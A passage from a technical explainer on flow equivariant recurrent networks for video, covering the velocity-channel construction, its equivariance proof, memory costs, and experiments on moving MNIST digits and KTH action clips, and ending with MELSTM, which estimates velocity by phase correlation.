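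Keller therefore keeps several copies of the memory, called velocity channels, each moving at its own fixed velocity. The network is called a flow equivariant recurrent neural network, or FERNN. It extends the idea of lifting, in which an image layer has one feature map for each orientation of a filter. A FERNN has one hidden state for each velocity in a chosen set V.

### One step of the network

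Write hₜ(ν, g) for the hidden state, where ν is the velocity channel and g is the position, or the position and orientation if the group includes rotations. At each time step the network does the following:

1. It applies the input filter U to the new frame and copies the result into every velocity channel.
2. It applies the recurrent filter W to the hidden state, using an operation called flow convolution.
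3. It moves the result in each channel ν by that channel's own velocity.
4. It adds the copied input and applies the nonlinearity σ.

In one line,

hₜ₊₁(ν) = σ(ψ₁(ν)·[hₜ ⋆ W](ν) + [fₜ ⋆ U](ν)),

where ψ₁(ν) is one frame's worth of movement at velocity ν. If V contains only the velocity 0, nothing moves and the network is a G-RNN.

Flow convolution extends group convolution to the velocity index:

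[h ⋆ W](ν, g) = Σ h(γ, m) W(γ − ν, g⁻¹m), summed over all velocities γ in V and all m in the group.

The weight depends on the relative pose g⁻¹m, as in group convolution, and on the relative velocity γ − ν. The same weight therefore connects channel 1 to channel 0 and channel 2 to channel 1.

The movement in each channel doesn't depend on the input. Channel +1 carries its contents to the right even when nothing in the video moves, so the network never has to estimate an object's speed.

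### Three frames in three channels

If the channels are −1, 0 and +1 and both filters pass on their inputs unchanged, each channel shifts its memory by its own velocity and adds the new frame. The bump moves from position 0 to 1 to 2.

| Latest frame | Channel −1 | Channel 0 | Channel +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 at position 0 | 1 at position 0 | 1 at position 0 |
| 1 | 1 at positions −1 and 1 | 1 at positions 0 and 1 | 2 at position 1 |
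| 2 | 1 at positions −2, 0 and 2 | 1 at positions 0, 1 and 2 | 3 at position 2 |

Channel 0 is the old accumulator, where the moving bump leaves a trail. Channel +1 moves with the bump and accumulates 3, the same total that a still bump produces in channel 0, so the moving bump stands out from the noise in its channel as clearly as the still one does.

The next table compares the final memories of the still and moving bumps. The third column shows the still bump's memory shifted by two places, the distance the moving bump has travelled. That column includes a channel −2, which the network does not have.

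| Channel | Still bump | Still bump, memory shifted two places | Moving bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 at 0, 1, 2 | 1 at 2, 3, 4 | 3 at 2 |
| 0 | 3 at 0 | 3 at 2 | 1 at 0, 1, 2 |
| −1 | 1 at −2, −1, 0 | 1 at 0, 1, 2 | 1 at −2, 0, 2 |
| −2 (missing) | 1 at −4, −2, 0 | 1 at −2, 0, 2 | |

Each entry in the last column equals the entry one row lower in the third column. The motion has shifted the memory by two places and raised its channel index by one. This happens because only the bump's velocity relative to the memory matters. A bump with velocity 1 moves ahead of a still memory at the same rate as a still bump moves ahead of a memory with velocity −1.

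Keller's Theorem 4.1 states this rule for every input sequence f and every velocity μ that we add to it:

hₜ[ψ(μ)·f](ν) = ψₜ₋₁(μ)·hₜ[f](ν − μ).

The subscript is t − 1 because the latest frame in hₜ is frame t − 1. The network is flow equivariant if the action on its output includes both the movement and the change of channel. Similarly, in group convolution, rotating an image rotates the four orientation maps and also cycles them.

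### The proof

The proof assumes that σ acts on each number separately and that the initial state has the same value at every position and in every channel. It also assumes that V contains every channel the formula refers to.

1. At time 0 the network has received no input. A uniform state stays the same when we move it or relabel its channels, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose the claim holds at time t. For the moving sequence, the input term in every channel is ψₜ(μ)·(fₜ ⋆ U), because the input convolution commutes with the movement of a single frame.
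3. The memory term in channel ν is ψ₁(ν)·ψₜ₋₁(μ)·[hₜ[f] ⋆ W](ν − μ). This uses the claim at time t and the fact that flow convolution commutes with both movement and relabelling, since its weights depend only on relative poses and velocities.
4. Flows with constant velocity that commute satisfy ψ₁(ν)·ψₜ₋₁(μ) = ψₜ(μ)·ψ₁(ν − μ). For shifts this says that ν + (t − 1)μ = tμ + (ν − μ).
5. Both terms now contain the factor ψₜ(μ), which we can take outside σ. The expression left inside is the ordinary update of channel ν − μ, because all channels receive the same input. The new state is therefore ψₜ(μ)·hₜ₊₁[f](ν − μ), which is the claim at time t + 1.

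The proof for a moving input failed in the G-RNN because the memory was one step behind the input and the two terms had no common factor. In a FERNN, step 4 turns this delay into a change of channel.

### Constant velocity and commuting flows

Step 4 is the only step that needs constant velocity. Suppose the input has moved by sₜ in total by frame t, and its latest move was vₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁. The same arithmetic gives ν + sₜ₋₁ = sₜ + (ν − vₜ), so the new state must be relabelled by vₜ. But the old state is relabelled by the previous move, vₜ₋₁. These shifts match at every step only if the velocity never changes.

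For example, if the bump visits positions 0, 1 and 3, no channel collects all three frames at one position. Channel +1 ends with a 2 at position 2 and a 1 at position 3. Channel +2, if the bank has one, ends with a 2 at position 3 and a 1 at position 4.

The step also requires the flows to commute, so that ψₜ(μ) and ψ₁(ν) can be applied in either order. Shifts commute with each other, and so do rotations of the plane about a fixed point. Shifts don't commute with rotations, so the theorem doesn't cover a bank that contains both. Keller's banks contain one or the other. Rotations in space about different axes don't commute either.

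Hosseinzadeh and colleagues prove that the flows of any continuous group form a group of their own only if all its transformations commute, and they build their own flow equivariant network for commuting transformations only. For example, if a steady turn about one axis acts on an object already turning steadily about another, the combined motion is generally not steady. For velocities that don't commute, Keller suggests replacing the difference γ − ν in the flow convolution with the more general Baker–Campbell–Hausdorff product. This defines a relative velocity but does not by itself repair step 4. The movement left over after taking out ψₜ(μ) is ψₜ(μ)⁻¹·ψ₁(ν)·ψₜ₋₁(μ), which generally changes with t, so no fixed relabelling of the channels accounts for it.

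### Why the earlier obstacles do not apply

A flow equivariant space-time filter cannot use distances that depend on the viewpoint, such as the one between two flashes of the lamp on the train. A FERNN instead calculates a separate answer for each viewpoint in its bank, so changing the viewpoint only changes which channel holds which answer. In steerable-feature terms, the bank uses an infinite-dimensional mixing rule, and Hosseinzadeh and colleagues note that this avoids the constraint that finite mixing matrices place on the filter.

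The same construction works for the ConvLSTM. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues call the result FELSTM, and it moves both memories. Each gate uses the moved hidden state, and the cell state follows

cₜ₊₁(ν) = kₜ(ν) ⊙ ψ₁(ν)·cₜ(ν) + iₜ(ν) ⊙ nₜ(ν).

We can check this with the earlier example of the jumping dot, where every gate is ½ and each new dot writes 0.4. In the ordinary network, the 0.2 left at the dot's old position broke the symmetry. In FELSTM, the channel that moves with the dot holds 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 at the dot's new position, just as channel 0 does for a still dot. Channel 0 also has 0.2 at the old position, but this no longer breaks the symmetry, because a still dot leaves the same pattern, 0.4 at the dot and 0.2 one jump behind it, in the channel that moves the opposite way.

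### Must every channel receive the same input?

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues prove that a linear input layer must copy the same encoded frame into every channel if its filters don't change with time and its output moves and changes channel as in the theorem, though Keller describes this copying as largely a design choice. Suppose channel ν had its own input filter U(ν). When the input starts to move at velocity μ, channel ν must take over the response that channel ν − μ gave before, so U(ν) must equal U(ν − μ). This holds for every μ, so all the filters are the same.

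Keller's alternative moves the input filters instead of the memory. The filter of channel ν moves at velocity ν, which has the same effect as shifting frame t back by tν places. The memory stays still, so the recurrence contains no shift. In the example, channel +1 collects its 3 at position 0 instead of position 2, and the motion of the input changes only the channel index. Keller prefers the first version because its update is the same at every step, while the moving filter depends on how much time has passed.

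### Errors at the edge of the bank

Channel −1 of the moving bump would match channel −2 of the still one, but the network has no channel −2. The theorem is exact only if V contains ν − μ whenever it contains ν and μ. On an unlimited line, {0} is the only finite set of whole-number velocities that meets this condition.

A finite bank can restore the symmetry exactly on a grid that wraps around. On a ring of 28 positions, a shift of 28 places per frame brings everything back to where it started, so 28 velocities are enough. A grid of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784. Keller's bank for drifting digits on such a grid has only 25, from −2 to 2 pixels per frame along each axis. The bank for rotating digits has nine velocities, from −40 to 40 degrees per frame in steps of 10, while covering the full circle would take 36.

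The theorem holds for fewer channels as the added velocity grows. With 25 channels, a motion of one pixel per frame along one axis leaves 20 channels with a counterpart, and a motion of two pixels per frame along both axes leaves nine. Losing the counterpart of a channel that holds only a trail may do little harm. The loss is serious when an object already moving at two pixels per frame gains another pixel per frame from a moving camera, because then no channel moves with the object.

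The filter W can spread the edge error inwards if it combines neighbouring velocities. Channel −2 then needs values from the missing channel −3, and the resulting error reaches channel −1 at the next step. In most experiments Keller therefore sets every weight between different channels to zero, which keeps an edge error in its own channel. The channels still share the same spatial weights, so whatever the network learns at one velocity applies at every other velocity in the bank. Mixing channels is useful when objects collide, because a collision changes an object's velocity and its memory has to move to another channel.

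### Velocities between the channels

An object that moves at 1.5 pixels per frame falls between channels 1 and 2. In either channel, the memory drifts away from the object by half a pixel per frame, leaving a trail 4.5 pixels long after ten frames. The network can tolerate this if its memory fades quickly or if its filters are wide enough to cover the trail.

Adding a channel at 1.5 doesn't fully solve the problem, because the memory would have to move by half pixels, and interpolation error would build up with each step. After ten half-pixel shifts that average neighbouring values, a single bright pixel covers eleven positions and its peak has fallen from 1 to about 0.25. Keller's networks for drifting digits avoid this loss by using only whole-pixel shifts. The networks for rotating digits have to interpolate at every step, so their equivariance is approximate even for velocities inside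 the bank.

### Taking the maximum over channels

The network's output should not depend on which channel holds the evidence. Before the final layers, Keller therefore takes the maximum over all channels at each position. With a complete bank, relabelling the channels doesn't affect this maximum, so it simply moves with the input. A classifier then averages over positions as well, which makes the result invariant to the motion. With only three channels the maximum is slightly wrong:

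| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still bump, maximum shifted two places | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving bump, maximum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The peak is correct, and the errors are confined to the weak trails around it.

The maximum also makes noise more prominent. Suppose the simple accumulator has 25 channels and every position in every frame has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. After three frames, the largest of the 25 values at an empty position averages about 2.8, nearly the height of the bump in its matching channel. After ten frames, the average is 5.9, while the bump has reached 10. A larger bank therefore needs longer sequences to separate an object from chance matches, unless training produces filters that suppress these matches.

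Predicting the next frame raises a further difficulty. In Keller's formulas, the decoder (the layers that turn the hidden state into an image) receives a state whose latest frame is t and must produce frame t + 1. With a complete bank, the maximum for a moving object is an exact shifted copy of the maximum for a still one, so it contains no information about velocity. The decoder, a convolutional network, would therefore place the moving bump at position 2, where it was last, instead of position 3. Moving every channel once more before taking the maximum would solve this, since channel +1 would carry its value of 3 to position 3. The formulas don't include this step, yet the trained networks predict well. The code may advance the memory in some other way, or the decoder may extract the velocity from the uneven trails that a finite bank leaves.

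### What the bank costs

A FERNN without mixing between channels has as many weights as the corresponding G-RNN. With V velocities, its hidden state is V times as large and its recurrent step takes V times as much arithmetic. In Keller's measurements on banks restricted to horizontal motion, memory use and training time both grew linearly with the number of velocities.

In two dimensions, that number grows with the square of the highest speed. The table shows this for the network for drifting digits, which has 128 feature maps of 28 by 28 pixels in each velocity channel.

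| Highest speed along each axis (pixels per frame) | Velocity channels | Numbers in the hidden state (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 121 | 12.1 |
| 10 | 441 | 44.3 |

Training usually requires storing the hidden state at every time step. Keller trains the network with 25 channels on batches of 128 sequences, each 20 frames long. At four bytes per number, the hidden states alone would take about 26 gigabytes, compared with about one gigabyte for the G-RNN.

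Rotation requires more memory and computation because the hidden state also has an index for orientation. With 36 orientations and nine angular velocities, Keller had to reduce the number of feature maps from 128 to 32 to fit the model on the hardware, and the state still contained 16.6 million numbers. Training took about 67 hours, compared with 15 for the drifting digits. Keller attributes much of this time to an inefficient implementation of the rotation and the recurrence.

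Keller suggests looking for a more compact design for flows, similar to steerable networks for orientations. This looks difficult for shifts, because a space-time filter with finite mixing matrices cannot be local if it uses earlier frames. But that result concerns linear filters, so it does not rule out a compact nonlinear design.

A network needs no extra channels for known motion. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) uses the same 25 velocities for objects in a scene that a simulated agent moves through. The agent's action aₜ shifts its whole view by a known amount, so the network moves channel ν by ν − aₜ pixels instead of ν. One bank then handles the objects' unknown velocities, and the agent's movement can change at every step without enlarging the memory. For motion that is neither known nor constant, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues estimate the velocity from the frames, which reduces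 the 25 copies of the memory to two in their experiments with moving digits.

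## What did flow equivariance buy in experiments?

Flow equivariance cut prediction error on synthetic videos of drifting digits by a factor of 54. On videos of people, the benefit was a few percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Both results come from Keller's 2025 paper, which mainly compared the FERNN with the G-RNN.

### Two digits drifting or turning

Keller makes each video in the Flowing MNIST dataset by picking two handwritten digits, giving each a random velocity and adding the two moving images together. Both digits start in the centre. In the translation version, each digit moves by −2 to 2 pixels per frame along each axis, which gives 25 possible velocities. A digit that leaves the 28-by-28 image on one side reappears on the other. In the rotation version, each digit turns about the image centre by up to 40 degrees per frame in either direction, in steps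 of 10 degrees.

The network receives ten frames and predicts the next ten, using its own predictions as input once the real frames run out. Both kinds of network have one recurrent layer with three-by-three filters and the same small decoder, so they have the same number of weights. Some of the FERNNs have a channel for every velocity in the data, and others have channels only for the slower ones. The errors below are mean squared errors in thousandths, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

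| Motion in the data | Network | Velocity channels | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 25 velocities | G-RNN | 1 | 8.1 ± 0.6 |
| Translation, 25 velocities | FERNN, up to 1 pixel per frame | 9 | 0.53 ± 0.08 |
| Translation, 25 velocities | FERNN, up to 2 pixels per frame | 25 | 0.15 ± 0.02 |
| Rotation, 9 velocities | G-RNN | 1 | 4.0 ± 0.5 |
| Rotation, 9 velocities | FERNN, up to 20 degrees per frame | 5 | 1.3 ± 0.05 |
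| Rotation, 9 velocities | FERNN, up to 40 degrees per frame | 9 | 0.61 ± 0.03 |

The full bank reduced the error 54-fold for translation and 6.6-fold for rotation. These differences are many times larger than the spread between runs, so chance cannot explain them. The FERNNs also reached a low error in far fewer training steps. The translation and rotation errors are not directly comparable, because the rotating digits have a blank border that doubles the number of pixels.

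The G-RNN's error was still about 97 per cent lower than that of a blank prediction, which would be about 260 on this scale, judging by the brightness of MNIST digits. Keller notes that all the networks' predictions look good to the eye on videos like those in training.

The FERNN with nine channels did well even though, in 87 per cent of the translation videos, at least one digit moves faster along some axis than any of its channels. The recurrent filter probably compensates by moving the memory one extra pixel per step. The G-RNN has the same filter, but nothing else moves its memory, so it can only follow digits that move at most one pixel per frame.

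The comparison therefore depends partly on a weak baseline. The two models also have equal numbers of weights but not equal resources, since the FERNN's 25 channels make its hidden state 25 times as large. Keller tried to correct for this by giving the G-RNN eight times as many feature maps, the most that would fit on the hardware. That multiplies the weights in its recurrent filter by 64, but its hidden state is still a third the size of the FERNN's. The G-RNN's error fell from 8.1 to 2.0 thousandths, a fourfold reduction that Keller calls marginal, and the FERNN's advantage narrowed from 54-fold to 13-fold. Extra feature maps do not widen the recurrent filter, so a G-RNN with five-by-five filters, which could follow every velocity in the data, would have been a stronger test.

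### Sequences longer than in training

Keller trained the networks on sequences of 20 frames. To test longer predictions, he gave them ten frames as before and had them continue to a total of 70 or 80 (the descriptions of the experiment differ). On drifting digits, the G-RNN's predictions degraded soon after frame 20, while the FERNN's stayed close to the true frames throughout.

The FERNN does better here because the channel that moves with a digit only has to keep the same picture and shift it by whole pixels, which loses no information. The G-RNN has to rebuild the digit at a new position at every step, and because it works from its own predictions, small errors accumulate.

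The test is easier in one respect than its length suggests, because the videos repeat. The image wraps around and all velocities are whole numbers of pixels, so every video starts over after at most 28 frames, and an 80-frame video goes through nearly three cycles. The test therefore measures how well a network preserves two digits, without requiring it to predict anything new after the first cycle.

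On rotating digits the FERNN's advantage was smaller, though its predictions stayed good for about 30 frames. Keller suspects that interpolation errors, which build up as the memory rotates, reduced the advantage.

### Velocities absent from training

In the test of zero-shot generalisation, the networks trained on slow digits and then had to predict faster ones. For translation, the training videos contained the nine velocities of up to one pixel per frame, and the test videos contained all 25. The FERNN had channels for all 25 from the start. It predicted the 16 new velocities almost perfectly, while the G-RNN was accurate only at the nine it had trained on.

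The rotation test had the same design, but its training range is uncertain. In the main text of the NeurIPS version, Keller gives it as up to 20 degrees per frame, but the figure caption and the appendix give 10. Keller's July 2025 preprint has the same discrepancy. Either way, training did not include turns of 30 or 40 degrees per frame, and the FERNN, whose bank reaches 40 degrees, predicted them almost perfectly. The test videos also included turns of 50 degrees, which are outside the bank and have no guarantee.

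The theorem largely predicts success at new velocities, because all the channels share their weights. The experiment shows that the guarantee still holds with a finite bank of channels and ordinary training. It does not show that a FERNN can discover velocities on its own, because the designer had already built the test velocities into the network.

The result also bears on the earlier puzzle of how the decoder knows where a digit will go next. A decoder that had learned to infer the velocity from leftover trails would probably have failed at new velocities. *Flow Equivariant World Models* gives a different form of the update, which it describes as equivalent to the original FERNN apart from changes for partial views:

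hₜ₊₁(ν) = ψ₁(ν)·σ(W ⋆ hₜ(ν) + U ⋆ fₜ).

Here the network adds the new frame first and then moves the channel. This puts the memory in the matching channel where the digit will appear in the next frame, so the decoder only has to draw it. If the 2025 code works this way, that would explain the transfer to new velocities.

### Velocities between the channels

In a separate test of incomplete banks, Keller trained four networks on digits that moved only horizontally, at every whole-number velocity from −5 to 5 pixels per frame. One was a G-RNN, and the other three were FERNNs with channels at all eleven velocities, at seven of them (−5, −3, −1, 0, 1, 3 and 5), or at three (−3, 0 and 3). At velocities without a channel, the FERNNs' error rose slightly but remained well below the G-RNN's.

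With seven channels, every missing velocity is one pixel from a neighbouring channel, a gap that a three-by-three filter can bridge. With three channels, the same holds for all missing velocities except −5 and 5. A designer could therefore save memory by spacing the channels two or three pixels apart. But the networks had seen all eleven velocities in training, so this experiment does not test zero-shot generalisation between channels.

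### Digits that collide

The theorem requires constant velocity, but Keller also tested a case that violates this requirement. In Bouncing MNIST, two digits bounce off each other and off the edges of a 28-by-48 image. Visible boxes around the digits and a line around the image make collisions easier to detect. The errors are again given in thousandths, this time over three training runs.

| Network | Test error |
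|---|---|
| G-RNN | 25 ± 0.3 |
| FERNN, separate channels | 18 ± 0.3 |
| FERNN, filter that mixes channels | 8.9 ± 0.9 |

By these figures, the FERNN with separate channels reduces the G-RNN's error by 28 per cent, not by nearly half as Keller writes. Mixing the channels reduces it by 64 per cent. The larger reduction fits the reason given earlier for mixing channels when objects collide. But the mixing network also has more weights than the other two, and the comparison includes no G-RNN of matching size, so some of the gain may come from the extra weights.

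### Recognising actions from a moving camera

The only experiment on real video used the KTH dataset, which contains 2,391 clips of 25 people running, jogging, walking, boxing, clapping or waving. Keller trained the networks on 16 of the people, used four others to choose the training settings, and tested on the remaining five. Each example was 16 greyscale frames of 32 by 32 pixels.

The original camera stood still, so Keller shifted the frames at a constant velocity of up to two pixels per frame along each axis to imitate slow camera motion. At the top speed, though, the picture drifts 30 of its 32 pixels in about 1.3 seconds. The shifts also wrap around, whereas a real camera would reveal new background at the edge. A real camera would also shake and change speed.

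The comparison also included a 3D CNN, a convolutional network with filters that span space and time, but no recurrent memory. The other addition was an enlarged G-RNN, mentioned earlier, which learns a five-by-five filter to move each of its 25 copies of the hidden state. All the networks had between 209,000 and 242,000 weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs. Guessing would give about 17 per cent.

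| Network | Fixed motion for each clip | New motion at each training step | Velocity changes halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D CNN | 62.6 ± 2 | 74.2 ± 1 | 59 ± 2 |
| Enlarged G-RNN | 63.9 ± 2 | 66.2 ± 4 | 62 ± 4 |
| G-RNN | 66.5 ± 3 | 68.4 ± 4 | 65 ± 3 |
| FERNN, 9 channels | 69.8 ± 3 | 69.4 ± 5 | 69 ± 4 |
| FERNN, 25 channels | 71.6 ± 4 | 75.1 ± 1 | 69 ± 2 |

The fixed-motion column is the main result. Keller describes the FERNN's lead there as significant but reports no statistical test. With only three runs per network, the 95 per cent interval for the larger FERNN's lead over the G-RNN, calculated from the published spreads, is about −3 to 13 points. Its lead over the 3D CNN is firmer, at about 1 to 17 points. These intervals reflect only the randomness of training. Every run used the same five test subjects, and a different five could change the networks' ranking.

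A FERNN's larger hidden state and its maximum over channels could each improve accuracy without any symmetry. The enlarged G-RNN has both features and did no better than the ordinary G-RNN, so they do not explain the FERNN's higher accuracy. A five-by-five filter can represent every shift in the bank exactly, but training started from random filters and apparently did not find the shifts. This control does not show whether a network that started from the correct shifts and could then adjust them would do as well as the FERNN.

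Adding feature maps to the G-RNN made it less accurate. With 25 times as many, its accuracy was 54.6 per cent, even after Keller lowered the learning rate to stabilise training. This network had about 92 million recurrent weights and was trained on data from only 16 people, so it probably overfitted.

### Augmentation and unfamiliar motion

The most important qualification is in a second column of results, which is missing from Keller's preprint. In the main experiment, each training clip kept the same motion throughout. When Keller instead drew a new motion for every clip at each training step, a form of data augmentation, the 3D CNN's accuracy rose from 62.6 to 74.2 per cent. The larger FERNN reached 75.1. With spreads of one point, that 0.9-point gap is no evidence of a difference, so an ordinary network with augmentation matched the equivariant one on this task. The FERNN still beat the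 G-RNN by 6.7 points, which suggests that moving the memory helps if the network has to be recurrent.

This objection applies less to digit prediction. Flowing MNIST draws new velocities at random for every training example, so both networks were trained with augmentation, and the FERNN still outperformed the other by a wide margin.

Keller also trained networks on still clips, or on clips that drifted by up to one pixel per frame, and tested them on faster drifts. Augmentation over the training range does not cover these speeds. The FERNNs kept more of their accuracy than the other networks but still lost some. Keller attributes this loss to the finite bank, which breaks exact equivariance and may let the network overfit to the training motion. At the fastest drift, most channels have no counterpart in the still clip, so the maximum over channels can change even though the person's action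 has not.

### Replications and later uses

No independent group appears to have replicated these experiments. The code is public, and Keller estimates that developing the models and running all the experiments took about 30 days on a single high-end graphics processor, so repeating the main ones would take little computing time.

Keller is a co-author of the known follow-up work. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues used the bank in gated recurrent networks, and Khaliliya and Keller extended flow equivariance to transformers. *Flow Equivariant World Models* compares a model that also compensates for the agent's own movement with a stripped-down baseline, the original FERNN adapted to an agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

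## What if the velocity keeps changing?

A bank of velocity channels is exactly equivariant only to motion at constant velocity. But a hand-held camera or a person walking around a room keeps changing velocity. Shifts of a four-frame video show how this case differs from the earlier ones.

| Transformation | Shift of frames 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Movement from frame to frame |
|---|---|---|
| Static symmetry | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
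| Flow | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Motion | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 1, 0, 3 |

A motion starts from no change and then varies continuously, with a velocity that may change over time. A flow is a motion with constant velocity. A video has separate frames, so continuity rules out almost nothing, and any sequence of shifts that starts at 0 counts as a motion. A sequence that starts elsewhere, such as 2, 3, 3, 6, is a static shift of 2 combined with the motion in the last row.

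Motions also form a group in cases where flows do not, such as rotations in space. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues prove that combining two motions, or undoing one, always gives another motion.

### A bump that moves and then stops

Suppose the bump from the earlier examples is at position 0, then 1, then 1 again. The table compares the three-channel bank of accumulators with a single memory that follows the bump's true velocity, moving one place and then staying put.

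| Latest frame | Channel −1 | Channel 0 | Channel +1 | Memory moved by the true velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 at 0 | 1 at 0 | 1 at 0 | 1 at 0 |
| 1 | 1 at −1 and 1 | 1 at 0 and 1 | 2 at 1 | 2 at 1 |
| 2 | 1 at −2, 0 and 1 | 1 at 0, 2 at 1 | 1 at 1, 2 at 2 | 3 at 1 |

No channel ends with a 3, and more channels would not help. In a channel with velocity ν, the three contributions end at positions 2ν, 1 + ν and 1. The last two coincide only if ν = 0, which puts the first at 0. Channel +1 had collected the first two frames in one place, but when the bump stopped, that evidence kept moving, and evidence had to build up again in channel 0.

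### Estimating the velocity

In October 2026, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues proposed a network that replaces the bank with an estimate. They call it MELSTM, for motion equivariant LSTM. At each time step it does the following:

1. It estimates a velocity uₜ from the frames so far, including the new frame fₜ.
2. It moves both the hidden state and the cell state by uₜ. Write Tₜ for this transport.
3. It computes the gates and the new content from the moved hidden state and the new frame, by the same convolutions as a ConvLSTM.
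4. It updates the two memories by cₜ₊₁ = kₜ ⊙ (Tₜ·cₜ) + iₜ ⊙ nₜ and hₜ₊₁ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ₊₁).

If the velocity estimate is always zero, MELSTM is an ordinary ConvLSTM. MELSTM doesn't need a velocity index, so its memory is the same size as a ConvLSTM's. It has to infer the velocity from the frames, whereas the model in *Flow Equivariant World Models* moves its memory by an agent's known movement.

### The condition on the estimate

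MELSTM is motion equivariant if its velocity estimate responds correctly when motion is added to the input. For shifts, adding ν to the input's velocity at some step must raise the estimate at that step by exactly ν.

When the bump is at positions 0, 1 and 1 in successive frames, the correct velocity estimates are 1 and 0. Adding a motion with total shifts of 0, 2 and 1 moves the bump to 0, 3 and 2. The added velocities are 2 and −1, so the estimates must become 3 and −1, which match the bump's new movements.

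In general, let ψₜ be the added transformation at frame t. The transport must change according to

Tₜ → ψₜ Tₜ ψₜ₋₁⁻¹.

The new transport, read from right to left, undoes the transformation added to the previous frame, makes the original move, and applies the transformation added to the current frame. The order doesn't matter for shifts. If sₜ is the total shift added to frame t, the new move is −sₜ₋₁ + uₜ + sₜ, which is the old estimate uₜ plus the added velocity sₜ − sₜ₋₁.

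An estimator can satisfy the rule and still be wrong, because the rule only constrains how the estimate changes. For example, an estimator that is always one place per step too fast satisfies it. For the bump at 0, 1, 1, it returns 2 and 1, and the accumulator ends with a 1 at each of positions 1, 2 and 3. If the input moves differently, the same useless smear moves with it. Equivariance therefore guarantees equal quality for all motions, but how good the result is depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

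### Where the proof cancels

The proof follows the same induction as before.

1. The initial memories are uniform, so transforming them changes nothing.
2. Suppose that at time t the hidden state has moved by ψₜ₋₁, the transformation of its latest frame. The recurrent convolution commutes with this, so the memory term before transport is ψₜ₋₁·(hₜ ⋆ W).
3. Transport turns it into ψₜ Tₜ ψₜ₋₁⁻¹ ψₜ₋₁·(hₜ ⋆ W). The two middle factors cancel and leave ψₜ Tₜ·(hₜ ⋆ W).
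4. The input term is ψₜ·(fₜ ⋆ U). Both terms now carry ψₜ, which comes outside the nonlinearity. The same cancellation works for the cell state, and the new memories have moved by ψₜ.

The estimate thus supplies exactly the step by which an ordinary network's memory lags behind the input, whatever the size of that step.

The theorem also covers rotations and motions that combine rotations with shifts. But MELSTM's maps have no index for orientation, so for rotations its filters must look the same in every direction, a restriction that lifting avoids. All the experiments use shifts.

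### Motion as a gauge symmetry

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues describe motion as a gauge symmetry, a term from physics. A gauge symmetry allows a different transformation at every point, whereas a global symmetry applies the same one everywhere. Because each point can then have its own coordinates, comparing values at two points requires a rule for carrying one value to the other. Physicists call this rule a connection, and they call the process of carrying the value parallel transport.

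For a video, the points are moments in time, and the coordinates say where the origin of the picture lies in each frame. If an object is at position 2 in one frame and 5 in the next, either the object moved or the origin did. The velocity estimate is the connection, and Tₜ is the parallel transport. In continuous time, with ψ̇ₜ for the rate of change of ψₜ, the condition on the estimate becomes

uₜ → ψₜ uₜ ψₜ⁻¹ + ψ̇ₜ ψₜ⁻¹,

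which is the law by which a gauge connection transforms. The first term expresses the old velocity in the new coordinates, and the second adds the new motion.

The correspondence is exact, but it leaves out much of what makes gauge fields interesting in physics, where carrying a value around a closed loop can change it, and that change represents a force. Time is a line, so it has no loops. We can therefore always make the estimated velocity zero at every moment by shifting each frame back by the total estimated movement so far. After this change of coordinates, Tₜ does nothing and MELSTM is a plain ConvLSTM.

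So a MELSTM with one memory gives the same result as stabilising the video, running a ConvLSTM on it, and moving the output back. This is the canonicalisation described earlier for rotated images, applied frame by frame. The MELSTM's advantage over separate stabilisation is that it can use its memory to estimate the motion, which helps when a scene contains several moving objects and no single shift can hold them all still.

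### Phase correlation

The experiments estimate velocity by phase correlation, a standard method with no trainable weights. It treats an image as a sum of waves. Shifting an image leaves the strength of each wave unchanged and changes its phase by an angle proportional to the shift. On a grid 36 pixels wide, a shift of two pixels changes the phase of the wave with one cycle by 20 degrees, the wave with two cycles by 40 and the wave with three by 60. The method computes the phase difference between two images for every wave, discards the strengths, and transforms the result back into a picture. If the second image is a shifted copy of the first, the picture is blank except for a single peak, whose position gives the shift.

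The method satisfies the condition exactly on a grid that wraps around. If the earlier image moves by sₜ₋₁ and the later one by sₜ, the displacement between them changes by sₜ − sₜ₋₁, and the peak shifts by the same amount.

The method's weaknesses also come from matching the two images by a shift. A repeating pattern such as a fence matches itself at several shifts, so it gives several peaks. In real images, content enters and leaves at the borders, so the second image is not an exact shifted copy of the first and the peak is lower and less sharp. A shift also cannot describe an object that turns or changes shape.

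### One memory for each object

When two digits move independently, comparing two successive frames gives two peaks, with no indication of which digit each belongs to. Matching each peak to the right digit is called the correspondence problem, and one mistake can mix up the digits for the rest of the video.

MELSTM keeps a few copies of its memory, called slots, that share all their weights and receive the same frames. From the third frame onwards, each slot averages its feature maps into one picture and estimates the shift from this picture to the new frame. A slot that holds one digit therefore estimates that digit's movement. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues call this slot tracking. Because the slot's memory has already moved by ψₜ₋₁ and the frame has moved by ψₜ, the estimate satisfies the condition.

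All slots start at zero and would otherwise stay identical, so the two strongest peaks in the phase correlation between the first two frames provide their first velocities. After that, the slots have to separate the digits without this help. In one training run, the velocity estimates were right about 66 per cent of the time at epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and above 99.5 per cent of the time by epoch 8. Phase correlation has no learned parameters, so the slots' pictures must have improved. A better velocity estimate keeps a digit's memory sharper, which in turn improves the next estimate.

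One can avoid the slow start by pairing each peak with the slot whose previous velocity is nearest, then withdrawing this help during training. The pairing breaks when a camera changes speed. Suppose the background has velocity 0 and a person has velocity 2. If the camera adds 2, the peaks are at 2 and 4. The peak at 2 now belongs to the background, but it goes to the slot that was following the person. Nearest-velocity pairing is therefore safe only when the camera's motion is constant. In the digit prediction task below, training with this temporary help ended at about the same error as training with slot tracking alone.

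### Does the guarantee extend to separate objects?

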